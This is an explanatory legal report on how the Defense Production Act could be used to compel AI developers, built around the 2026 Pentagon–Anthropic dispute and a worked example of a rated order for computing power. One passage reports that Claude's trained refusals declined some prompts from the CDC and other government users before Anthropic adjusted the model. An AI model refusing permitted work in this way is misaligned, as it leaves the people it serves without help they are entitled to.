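# Wartime Compulsion of AI Companies: The Defense Production Act, Requisition and Nationalization

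## What a state can demand from an AI company

In a war or an emergency, a state has legal powers to make a firm fill government orders before others, make it accept a contract it would have declined, take its property in return for payment, or run the business itself for a time. The main American statute of this kind is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the act's core powers suit steel mills and tank factories. An AI developer instead sells the use of a model, on conditions that the developer sets.

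In February 2026 the US government threatened to use the law to override such conditions. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons pick and attack targets without human involvement. Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop both limits and threatened penalties that included an order under the DPA, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. He did not invoke the Act. Instead, the administration barred Anthropic from supplying the government, and the company went to court.

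Accounts differ on what Hegseth threatened to compel. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who was in the room. Heck said that the Pentagon might force the company to provide its services without the restrictions. A senior defense official told Axios that the idea was to make Anthropic adapt the model itself, without any safeguards. Much of the law depends on this difference, since Heck's version would require new contract terms and the official's would require perhaps months of engineering.

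### What there is to compel

The simplest demand is for service. The developer, or a cloud company working with it, runs the model, and the state sends requests. Rozenshtein gives the basic case, in which the government gets priority over other customers for the same product.

Since March 2025 the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's part in deployment ended once it had handed the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. After that the company could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. An order to keep Claude Gov running would therefore have to cover the firms that host it, and Anthropic might have to do little more than leave the license in place.

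A state may also want data centers full of AI chips, which can run or train any developer's model, including one that the government owns. Developers often rent this capacity, so the demand may well fall on a cloud company instead. The DPA covers "materials, services, and facilities", which looks broad enough to include a data center.

A state can also demand the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without further help from the developer. Weights fit badly into laws about taking property. Unlike the owner of a seized truck, a developer whose weights are copied still has them but no longer controls who uses them. The copy keeps any refusals the developer trained into the model, but it does not include monitoring software that ran beside the model on the developer's servers, unless the state takes that too.

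Staff work is harder to take because people have to perform it. The Pentagon had been buying some of it under a two-year agreement, awarded to Anthropic in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million, to integrate and optimize AI across the department. Changing a model also requires staff work. Judge Lin found that Claude has no equivalent of an ordinary software update, and that to change a deployed model Anthropic must train a new one to replace it. A state that wants the model to behave differently therefore needs either the developer's engineers, or its own engineers and a copy of the weights.

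Information is the mildest demand and the only one the US government has imposed on AI developers under the DPA. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, used the Act's information-gathering title to make companies report on their training runs, model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Boak (2024) covered the start of the safety test reports in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans called even this an overreach. Some senators in both parties still wanted more reporting after the order was rescinded. Their October 2026 bill would direct the defense secretary to set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

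### Where a restriction can sit

"Without restrictions" is a vague demand because a developer can restrict a model in three ways. A usage policy sets contract terms on what customers may not do with the model. Runtime safeguards are monitors and filters that run beside the model and flag or block requests. Trained refusals come from training the model to decline certain tasks. The commercial version of Claude has all three, but Judge Lin found that Claude Gov had a looser usage policy and far weaker runtime safeguards.

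Anthropic's usage policy for military work was already permissive by January 2026. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but kept the two prohibitions that the parties later disputed. Judge Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If an analyst had broken the policy, the model would have answered or declined according to its training, and Anthropic would have learned of the breach only if somebody told it. It could then have complained, sued or declined to renew, like any supplier whose customer breaks a contract.

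Runtime safeguards on the commercial model can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had a single limited monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block a request or affect the model's answer. An order to strip the runtime safeguards from Claude Gov would therefore have removed almost nothing.

A state that takes a model's weights also gets the refusals trained into them. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas described two kinds. Anthropic has blocked Claude from specific tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude more generally to follow a "constitution", a set of written principles that includes balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Katsas added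 that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked.

Judge Lin's order describes one such episode, a modest one. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. So Anthropic was willing to address refusals when it had no objection to the work.

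The two courts emphasized different facts about how much leverage training gives a developer over a customer that already has the model. Lin stressed that a deployed Claude model is static, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before the Pentagon approves it. The D.C. Circuit majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior anew in each version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber", a phrase quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Both points can be true, because Anthropic could not interfere with the copy the military was running, but the military would want the next model, and only Anthropic could train it.

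The clause disputed in February was in the usage policy, the only place where a restriction can be lifted just by changing the wording. But new wording might not have given the Pentagon what it wanted. Amodei had told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. If he was right, part of the obstacle was Claude's lack of ability, which no order can fix.

### The forms of compulsion

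A state can reach for these things in several ways, which run roughly from mild to severe.

A state can demand priority, which means the firm sells its usual product at its usual price but serves the state first. Under the DPA, the government does this by placing a rated order, which a firm must generally accept and fill before its other work.

Compelled acceptance is a duty to take on a government contract that the firm would have refused. The DPA allows the president to "require acceptance and performance" of contracts from anyone he finds capable of performing them. AI developers fear being forced to accept a contract with an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use the model for any legal purpose. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows the president to compel such a contract.

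Allocation is government control over how materials, services or facilities are distributed among users. During the Korean War, officials rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. A similar order today might reserve a share of a data center for defense work and leave the rest for commercial customers.

Requisition is the compulsory taking of property, or of its use, in return for payment. The firm has to give up something, such as a building, a rack of servers or conceivably a copy of the weights, but it does not have to perform any service, and the rest of its business continues.

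In a seizure, the state takes possession of the whole business and directs its operation, usually temporarily, while ownership stays private. The same employees keep working but take their instructions, indirectly, from a government official. This arrangement suits a plant whose value lies in its furnaces better than an AI developer, whose value lies partly in researchers who can resign.

Nationalization transfers the firm's ownership, or lasting control over it, to the state.

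| Form | Who owns | Who operates | Who decides on use | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | Firm | Firm | Firm's usual terms apply; the state decides only who comes first | State, as a customer |
| Compelled acceptance | Firm | Firm | State, as far as the imposed contract reaches | State, at the contract price |
| Allocation | Firm | Firm | State decides who receives what, and on which conditions | Whoever receives the supply |
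| Requisition | State, or still the firm if the state takes only the use | State or its contractor | State | State, through compensation |
| Seizure | Firm | State, often through the existing managers | State | The business covers its running costs; the state may owe the owners compensation |
| Nationalization | State, or private owners without control | State or a board it appoints | State | State, by compensating the former owners |

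In the United States, the payments in the lower half of the table are based on the Constitution, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use.

The column on use matters most for a dispute like Anthropic's. Priority leaves the usage policy in force. With compelled acceptance and allocation, the outcome depends on whether "conditions" can include freeing the buyer from the seller's rules. From requisition downward, the state decides how the property is used because it holds it, and the dispute is over whether it may take the property at all. Under any of the six, someone still has to do the work of retraining a model.

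The ranking also measures severity by what the firm loses, which can be misleading for AI. Seizing a developer for three months takes more from the firm than requisitioning one copy of its weights. But the owners get their company back when the seizure ends, whereas a government that keeps a copy of the weights can keep running the model for years.

### Purchasing, regulation and exclusion

Much of what governments do to AI companies falls into none of these categories. In ordinary purchasing, a company can refuse, even if the buyer bargains hard. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include the "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, but a company that disliked the clause could sell elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it wanted a different vendor. Purchasing also seems to have given the Pentagon much of what it sought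 by threatening to use the DPA. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, observe that the Pentagon's deals with other AI companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models, although they doubt that it has found an adequate replacement for Claude.

The DPA also includes purchasing powers, so a headline about "using the Act" doesn't necessarily mean the government forced anyone to do anything. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration turned to DPA funding, which refiners accept by agreement, to raise gasoline and diesel output.

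A company can comply with a ban by doing nothing, whereas a compelled contract requires it to act. Reporting duties fall in between because they require only a small act. Regulation can also bind the customer instead of the developer. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should have set rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance itself, in which case Anthropic would probably have been more comfortable selling to the military and the threat would never have arisen.

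Exclusion bars a firm from supplying the government, for example by naming it a supply chain risk. Under the 2018 procurement law that the D.C. Circuit applied, an agency can refuse contracts with a supplier and also bar its contractors from using that supplier in work for the agency. This goes well beyond buying from someone else. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, drew the same contrast, noting that the Pentagon had bypassed the ordinary procurement channels for winding down a contract.

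Excluding a company from government business does not give the state its services, model weights or staff time, and the reasoning is opposite to that of the DPA. Judge Lin pointed out that an order under the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, whereas the designation treated it as a threat. Hegseth's February 27 announcement nonetheless combined elements of exclusion and compulsion. He cut Anthropic off from military business but declared that the company "will continue to provide" its services to the Pentagon for up to six months. About an hour earlier, President Trump had posted that Anthropic had better be helpful during the phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences". Neither man named a statute that would require the company to help.

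## Priority orders, forced contracts and allocation under the Defense Production Act

Section 101 of the DPA comes closest of any statute to making an unwilling AI company help. In this section, now in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, Congress gave the president the powers of priority, compelled acceptance and allocation. The priority power covers contracts that he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He can compel acceptance only "for the purpose of assuring such priority", but he can allocate "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks the national defense needs.

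Several details of section 101 matter for AI. It excludes employment contracts, so the president can use it to bind a company but not to keep a researcher in her job. Congress did not add services to the list of things he can allocate until 1991; the list had previously named materials and facilities. Because the power to force companies to accept contracts depends on the power to set priorities, a company can argue that Congress meant only to let the president move defense orders ahead of others, not rewrite the seller's terms.

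### When the president must find a shortage

Under section 101(b), the president may use these powers "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" only if he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. He must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

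The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this limit more broadly, treating the finding as a condition on any use of Title I, the part of the Act that contains section 101. The statute does not support that reading, because a rated order for one defense contract does not control the general distribution of anything. The clause's history also supports the narrower reading. In June 1953, in the last weeks of the Korean War, Congress kept the powers for defense production but generally ended them for the civilian market, with this exception for severe shortages.

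The Pentagon would need to find that AI chips are scarce before it could decide who in the whole country may buy them, but it could place a rated order for an AI model without a scarcity finding. Control over cloud computing is harder to classify, because section 101(b) covers the distribution of a "material" and cloud computing is a service. Read literally, the clause does not protect cloud customers, though a court might be reluctant to give them less protection than chip buyers.

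### Who can issue a rated order

Presidents seldom use section 101 themselves. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, delegates the powers to cabinet secretaries by type of resource. The agriculture secretary is responsible for food, for example, and the health secretary for medical supplies. The Commerce Department is responsible for "industrial resources", which in practice means most of what the other departments do not cover, presumably including AI models and data centers. Commerce in turn lets the Pentagon and a few other agencies put ratings on their own orders for approved programs, so the Pentagon can place these orders without going back to the president.

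On September 8, 2026, President Trump changed these delegations, but only for energy. His order, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*, lets the interior secretary and the energy secretary each use the energy powers independently, where previously only the energy secretary held them. It also gives both of them, and the commerce secretary, a special power in section 101(c) to set priorities and allocate supplies to maximize domestic energy production. The change might affect a data center's power supply, but Commerce and the Pentagon would still handle orders aimed at a model or at computing capacity.

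### From receipt to delivery

Commerce's rules for rated orders are in part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A rated order looks much like any other purchase order, except that it must have four elements:

- a rating, which combines the letters DO or DX with a symbol for the program
- a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count)
- the signature of someone with authority to place rated orders
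- a statement that this is a rated order certified for national defense use and that the supplier must follow the rules.

An order that lacks any of these is an ordinary order. The Department of Commerce (2025) warns suppliers that a firm that gives such an order priority has no protection if its other customers sue.

DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated work. A firm has fifteen working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and ten for a DX order. In an emergency, the order can shorten the limit to as little as twelve hours for an imminent hazard, or six hours once the hazard has occurred.

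A firm must normally accept a rated order. It cannot charge the government more than it charges for a comparable unrated order, or impose different terms. If it cannot deliver by the date in the order, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. Commitments to commercial customers do not justify a later date, because the firm must delay those customers' orders to make room. Rated orders it has already accepted can justify one, because a new DO order cannot displace an earlier DO or DX order, and a new DX order cannot displace an earlier DX order.

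A firm may also refuse an order on certain grounds, so long as it does not discriminate among customers and Commerce does not direct otherwise. It can refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or an order for something it does not supply. A dispute over a usage policy would depend largely on these words. The firm can also refuse a private buyer who makes the same item, or an order whose acceptance would break another order under the Act.

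The remaining ground for refusal covers items that a supplier makes or acquires only for its own use. If the supplier has filled no orders for the item in the past two years, it can reject a rated order. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of its production, that it sold in that period. AI developers keep large clusters of chips for training their own models, and a developer that has never rented those chips out would have a good argument for keeping them, though the argument would be weaker for one that rented out spare capacity last year.

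A rating also travels down the supply chain. A firm that needs parts or services to fill a rated order must place rated orders for them with its suppliers, who must do the same with theirs. In Commerce's example, a company with a rated order for a navigation system passes the rating to its semiconductor supplier. Small purchases are exempt if the firm can get timely delivery without a rating. A firm needs specific authority to use its rating to buy production equipment or expand its plant. A developer with a rated order could therefore get priority over other tenants at a rented data center, but would need that authority to get priority on chips for a new one. Suppliers abroad are not bound by ratings, because the rules have no force outside the United States.

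*Penalties*, in the U.S. Code, sets the maximum penalty for willful disobedience at a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine has not changed since 1950 and would be trivial for a large AI company, though the prison term might worry the executive who signs the refusal. An injunction would probably be more effective. If the government shows that a firm has broken the rules or is about to, the U.S. Code directs the court to order compliance, and a company that defied the order would be in contempt of court.

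The Act protects firms from liability for damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with a rule or order under it, even if a court later finds that rule or order invalid. Complying is therefore safer for a company that doubts whether an order is lawful. If it complies, its commercial customers cannot recover damages for the disruption, but if it refuses and the order turns out to be lawful, its managers may face prosecution.

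### A rated order for computing power

Suppose a developer uses 100,000 AI chips to run its models for customers. It sells reserved capacity, meaning a fixed number of chips that serve only one customer. Ordinary commercial customers have 75,000 chips, a defense contractor has 15,000 under an earlier DO-rated order, and 10,000 are idle. The developer trains its next model on a separate cluster that it has never rented out.

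The Pentagon orders 30 percent of the serving capacity, or 30,000 chips, for ninety days from June 1. The order is rated DO-A7, where A7 means defense electronics and communications equipment. The developer's lawyers check that it contains the four elements required of a rated order. If the start date is missing, the developer can treat the order as unrated and negotiate as it would with any other customer. If the order is complete, the developer has fifteen working days to reply.

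The developer has little ground for refusing. It already sells reserved capacity, so it cannot claim that it doesn't supply the service the Pentagon wants. It would have a better argument if the Pentagon had asked for bare chips to run another company's model. Its customers' existing bookings are not a valid reason to refuse either, because they are unrated. The new order cannot displace the earlier rated order for 15,000 chips, but the remaining 85,000 are more than enough to fill it. The developer accepts the order at the price it charges its other large customers.

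The developer then has to find the chips. A firm must change its schedules only when it cannot otherwise meet the delivery date, so the developer uses the 10,000 idle chips first. It takes the other 20,000 from commercial customers, who lose a little over a quarter of what they had. Commerce's rules rank conflicting rated orders by delivery date and then by date of receipt, but they do not rank unrated orders. The developer can therefore cut every customer by the same proportion, or drop a few large customers and keep serving the rest in full.

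A hospital group that loses its reserved AI capacity because of a rated order cannot collect damages for the interruption, even if its contract promises them, and the priority rules offer it no payment from the government either. An aircraft maker might do better if it uses the developer's model to fill a DO-rated Pentagon contract, because it can then place a rated order with the developer that has the same rank as the Pentagon's. After one large order of this kind, defense contractors would have a strong reason to review their AI subscriptions and attach a rating wherever the rules allowed.

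A DX rating would make little difference here. It would outrank the earlier DO order, but the developer would still take the chips from unrated customers as long as they had enough.

The developer may rent some of its chips from a cloud company. If it needs more from that company to fill the order, it passes on the DO-A7 rating, and the cloud company displaces other customers, some of whom may never have dealt with the developer. The developer can keep its training cluster out of the order on the own-use ground, unless Commerce directs otherwise.

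A rated order works poorly when the Pentagon does not yet know how much capacity it will need, because a buyer cannot use one to get more than it needs or earlier than it needs it. To reserve capacity, the government has to use allocation.

### How allocation works

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions* defines three kinds of allocation order that Commerce can issue. A set-aside requires a firm to reserve capacity for future rated orders. An allotment sets the maximum quantity of something that may go to a particular defense use. A directive requires a firm to take a certain action or refrain from it. Commerce's examples of directives include stopping production of an item, prohibiting the use of a facility, and diverting a service from one purpose to another.

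These powers reach much further than priority does, and Commerce has limited its own use of them. Its *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), published in the Federal Register, allows allocation only when rated orders alone cannot secure enough supply for national defense, or could do so only by causing severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. The single order for 30,000 chips in the example above would probably meet neither test. If dozens of agencies were placing such orders at once and commercial services were failing at random, a set-aside of, say, a fifth of every large data center might do less damage than the orders.

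Before it acts, Commerce must also write a plan that identifies the shortage, the suppliers, the percentage of capacity for each purpose, the start and end dates, and the effect on civilian customers. It must distribute orders equitably among suppliers and may not require any of them to give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Commerce would therefore struggle to justify an allocation order that applied to an AI company that had displeased the government but not to its competitors.

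Firms must comply with an allocation order and cannot raise their prices because of it. A firm that can comply only in part must tell Commerce at once and do as much as it can.

### How presidents have used the Act

Much recent DPA activity falls under Title III, which funds production through loans, purchases and subsidies. The government has lately also used it to buy equity stakes.

| Period | Use | Title | Compulsion |
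|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–53 | Rationing of metals in the Korean War | I | Yes |
| 2020–21 | Ventilators, vaccines and other medical supplies | I and III | For some firms |
| 2023–25 | Reports from AI developers | VII | Yes, but only to report |
| April 2026 | Natural gas and other energy projects | III | No |
| June 2026 | Munitions | Apparently VII | No |

The Korean War remains the main example of allocation. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, which began in 1951, officials divided the country's steel, copper and aluminum among government agencies. The agencies passed their quotas down to contractors, and makers of civilian goods had to manage with the share officials left them. Congress even added provisions on the slaughter of livestock and the allocation of meat, which it removed in 1953. The Act originally had seven titles, of which the U.S. Code (2023) retains only Titles I, III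 and VII. The title on requisition lapsed in 1953.

The government returned to compulsion during the Covid pandemic. In an order of March 18, 2020, President Trump found that ventilators and protective equipment met the test in section 101(b), and let the health secretary control their distribution in the civilian market. Nine days later he told the secretary to use the Act to make General Motors accept and prioritize contracts for ventilators. The company had already been working on them, so the episode is weak evidence of what the Act can do to an unwilling firm. The government later put priority ratings on vaccine contracts, which helped manufacturers get supplies ahead of other buyers. It also paid to expand production, and in 2021 Congress added $10 billion for the purpose.

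President Biden used section 705 in Title VII to impose a reporting duty on AI developers in October 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The section lets the president demand records and testimony, with the same maximum penalty of $10,000 and a year in prison. If a company requests confidentiality for the information it hands over, the president may release it only if he determines that withholding it would harm the national defense.

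The actions of 2026 were milder still. In April Trump issued a series of determinations under Title III, including one that the capacity to move, process and store natural gas is essential to national defense. The determinations allowed the government to spend money on such projects.

In June Trump turned to munitions. The war with Iran had run down American stocks, including interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). In a memorandum to Hegseth, quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, he found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". That wording comes from section 708 in Title VII, which lets the president bring companies together to make voluntary agreements, with some protection from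 antitrust law. So the memorandum seems to have been a step toward letting arms makers cooperate, not an order to produce anything.

Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to this drift, arguing that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime statute into a general tool for subsidizing industries they favor. The pattern also leaves AI companies with very few recent examples of a firm that refused a contract and had to perform it anyway. The Pentagon routinely puts ratings on weapons contracts, but the suppliers generally want the work, and the rating only changes the order in which they do it.

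### The Act as a brake on AI

In September 2026 Trump said the Act could be used to rein in AI. That would reverse its usual purpose, since presidents have used it to get more of something or get it sooner. The February threat against Anthropic was also an attempt to get more use out of Claude.

Withholding computing power is the most plausible way to block AI training under the Act. Training a leading model requires many chips running together for a long time. A directive can "prohibit the use of selected materials, services, or facilities", and on those words alone, Commerce could tell data center operators not to run training jobs above a certain size. Section 101 also lets the president judge what national defense requires, and he could reasonably think that a dangerous model threatens it.

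Allocation is a way of dividing up a supply, which makes it difficult to use for a ban on large training runs. The government kept copper from civilian manufacturers in 1951 because it wanted the copper for weapons. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used an allocation order to stop exporters from shipping certain masks and gloves abroad without its approval, because American hospitals needed them. A training ban would instead leave the chips idle, or move them to other commercial work, without meeting any defense need for computing power.

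Commerce's current rules make the government's problem worse because they allow allocation only when rated orders cannot secure enough supply or would disrupt the economy too much. A safety ban meets neither condition. Commerce could rewrite the rules, but the Act requires it to follow the ordinary rulemaking procedure, which usually includes public comment. The president could also try to act directly under the statute. A court would then have to decide whether "allocating" a service can mean withholding it from everyone, and the word's long association with shortages would count against him.

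The government would have a stronger legal case for diverting computing power. If the military needed a very large amount of it, for example to defend networks during a cyberattack, Commerce could order data centers to switch capacity from training to that work, which would slow developers' training. But the government would have to show a real need of about that size, and each order must have an end date. Such orders could delay a model by some months but would be a poor basis for lasting control over AI development.

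Title VII offers gentler tools. The government could restore reporting duties under section 705 to learn more about what developers are training. It could also use section 708, which would bind only developers that chose to take part. AI developers that agreed to slow down might face an antitrust suit, but they could have a defense if the president had approved their agreement under section 708. The president would first have to find that there may be a direct threat to national defense, as Trump did for munitions in June.

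### When the powers expire

Most of the Act is temporary. Section 717 sets the end date, which Congress has moved many times. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2014) counted more than 50 reauthorizations as of 2014. The stopgap funding law of September 2026 moved the date from September 30, 2026 to December 11, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of that part of the law, replaces one date with the other and adds no new limits on the powers.

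Congress could pass a longer extension in the annual defense bill, as it did in 2018. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, and the December 11 date apparently had not changed.

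A lapse would end the government's power to issue new rated orders and allocation orders under section 101(a). It would also end the power to demand information under section 705. Several things would survive, as the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* and related provisions make clear:

- Firms must still carry out contracts and other obligations that they entered into under the Act before the lapse.
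- The government can still sue or prosecute over earlier violations.
- The shield from liability in section 707 is permanent, and so is the section on voluntary agreements.
- Under a separate law of 1975, the president keeps the energy power in section 101(c).

Thus a developer that had accepted a rated order on December 1 could not drop it on December 12, but it could refuse a new one. It is less clear whether the old order would still take priority over the developer's commercial work, because the statute preserves the contract but contains nothing about its priority.

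Congress has let the powers lapse before, once during a war. They expired on October 20, 1990, while American troops were gathering in the Gulf, and Congress did not renew them until August 1991. They lapsed again from March to October 1992. Congress backdated both renewals. A company that refused an order during a lapse therefore risked Congress later treating the powers as having been in force all along, although a court might well be unwilling to punish a refusal that was lawful at the time.

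The government has a substitute, which it turned to during the first of those gaps. On January 8, 1991, days before the air war began, President George H. W. Bush delegated separate priority powers under the Selective Service Act, the law better known for the military draft. Commerce's rules still rely on both statutes. The draft law would let the military keep placing priority orders after December 11, but it covers "articles and materials", terms that fit access to an AI model awkwardly. Commerce's rules draw on it only for priorities, so it would not replace the lost allocation power.

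### A bill to require an emergency

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031 and narrow Title I. The president can currently use section 101 without an emergency, and Congress requires agencies to write rules for "both emergency and nonemergency conditions". Under the bill, he could invoke Title I only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster he had declared under the main federal disaster law, or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 on April 15, 2026. The Congressional Research Service noted that nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by mid-August.

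The change would have made some difference in February. Hegseth could not have relied on the general needs of national defense, and the president would have had to connect Claude to a particular emergency. This would make the Act harder to use as a bargaining threat, because the White House would have to state publicly what the emergency is and why an AI company's services would address it. It would do less to constrain a president determined to go ahead, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves and courts have usually been unwilling to second-guess whether one exists. The requirement might have more effect on routine procurement, where the Pentagon now rates weapons contracts in peacetime as well as in war.

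## Could the Act override a developer's usage policy?

In February 2026 the Pentagon already had Claude, and section 101 would have let it put its orders ahead of every other customer's. Neither would have removed the two prohibitions in Anthropic's contract. To remove them under the DPA, the government would need an argument like this:

1. Running an AI model for a customer is a "service" under the Act.
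2. The same model without the contractual limits is the same service.
3. The president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defense.
4. He can therefore order the developer to supply the model without the limits.

No court has ruled on this argument, because the government never issued the order. In *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, Grantham-Philips quotes Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, as saying that no government had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service. Dodge expected the government to lose if it tried. Other lawyers who have studied the Act think the question is closer.

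### Is a hosted model a service?

A developer would gain little by disputing this. The U.S. Code defines services to include any effort "needed for or incidental to" the delivery or use of an industrial resource or a "critical technology item". Critical technology includes any technology the president designates as essential to national defense, according to the text on GovInfo, the federal government's document site. He could designate large AI models in a one-page order, and running one on a server would then be effort needed for its use. Rozenshtein adds that President Biden's reporting rules make it harder for a developer to argue that the Act does not reach AI at all.

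The developer could argue instead that the order has too little to do with "national defense". James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, anticipated this objection in *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), where he lists it first among six challenges that the government is likely to face if it uses the Act on AI. But the statutory definition covers military production, homeland security and "any directly related activity", as Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues note in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024). Analyzing intelligence is not production in the usual sense, but a judge would probably hesitate to rule that software the military uses in its operations is unrelated to defense.

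### Same service or new product?

The government would argue that dropping the usage policy changes the contract but not the product, since the model's weights and abilities stay the same. Judge Lin's finding that the policy was "a purely contractual limit" would support this argument. Anthropic could cite its lack of technical control as evidence that it was no danger to military systems, but in a DPA case that fact suggests that Claude is the same product with or without the policy.

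According to Rozenshtein, Anthropic would likely reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells. It offers no one a version without them, so the government would be asking for a new product. This argument has some basis in how software is sold. Companies often sell one program under several licenses at different prices, and buyers treat the home and business editions as different products. An AI customer usually buys only permission to use the model, and the usage policy defines the limits of that permission.

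This reply is too broad because it would let almost any supplier escape the Act. A steel mill in 1951 could have written "civilian use only" into its contracts and then claimed that it did not make steel for tanks. The government's position is too broad as well. If contract terms are never part of a product, the government could also remove a supplier's warranty exclusions or liability cap and say that it was still buying the same thing.

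The label matters because the Act may not let the government demand new products. Baker finds it clear that companies must give priority to existing contracts, less clear that they must accept new ones, and less clear still that they must supply things they do not ordinarily make. Section 101 refers to performance "under" contracts, which suggests contracts that already exist, but it also lets the president require "acceptance" of contracts. The government stated on its websites that firms must accept contracts even for products they do not ordinarily make. During the pandemic, officials and companies settled the matter case by case. General Motors and Ford teamed up with firms that already made ventilators, and Merck produced Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under license. Baker concludes that if Congress wants to compel companies to supply unfamiliar products, "it ought to be clearly stated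 in the law".

The government has the stronger argument on new contracts for existing products, because a power to require acceptance would do almost nothing if it covered only contracts that a firm had already accepted. The text is more evenly balanced on new products. The president can compel "any person he finds to be capable" of performing, and Anthropic is plainly capable of providing Claude under a looser contract. But a firm can be capable of providing many things it has never sold, and Congress gave no sign that it meant the power to cover all of them.

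### Grounds for refusing the order

Two of the grounds for refusing a rated order could help a developer here. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) lists one concerning the seller's "regularly established terms of sale or payment" and another concerning "a service not performed".

The first of these grounds suits a usage policy better, because the developer has to show only that the two prohibitions are terms of sale it regularly insists on, not that unrestricted Claude is a different product. The government might reply that "terms of sale" means things like credit and delivery, and that Anthropic's terms were negotiable because it had already loosened its policy for military customers. Anthropic could answer that it kept these two prohibitions even then. A developer that had waived them for one favored customer would be in a much weaker position,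 since a supplier may use these grounds only if it does not discriminate among customers.

Commerce's wording on services also favors AI companies. It lets a firm refuse a service "not performed", which could also cover a service that the firm could provide but chooses not to. The Transportation and Agriculture Departments have their own versions of the rule. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, these let a firm refuse a service only if it is "not capable of being performed". A developer such as Anthropic could not meet that test, because it could immediately run Claude without the usage policy.

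These defenses apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", which is a serious weakness. The Pentagon can place a rated order itself, but it would need the Commerce Department to remove the defenses. The president could also bypass the rules. Bullock and colleagues point out that the grounds for refusal come from agency regulations and not from the Act, so in their view those grounds do not limit the president's power to compel acceptance by executive order. The Act partly supports this view, since it tells agency heads, not the president, to issue rules for using these powers. But neither Commerce nor the president can order more than the Act allows, so overriding the rules would still leave Baker's question about what Congress authorized.

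### What "conditions" can mean

Allocation avoids some of these difficulties because eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* has no list of grounds for refusal like the one for rated orders. Baker calls the allocation clause's language broad, "if not breathtaking". Rozenshtein thinks its breadth arguably favors the government in the dispute over contract terms.

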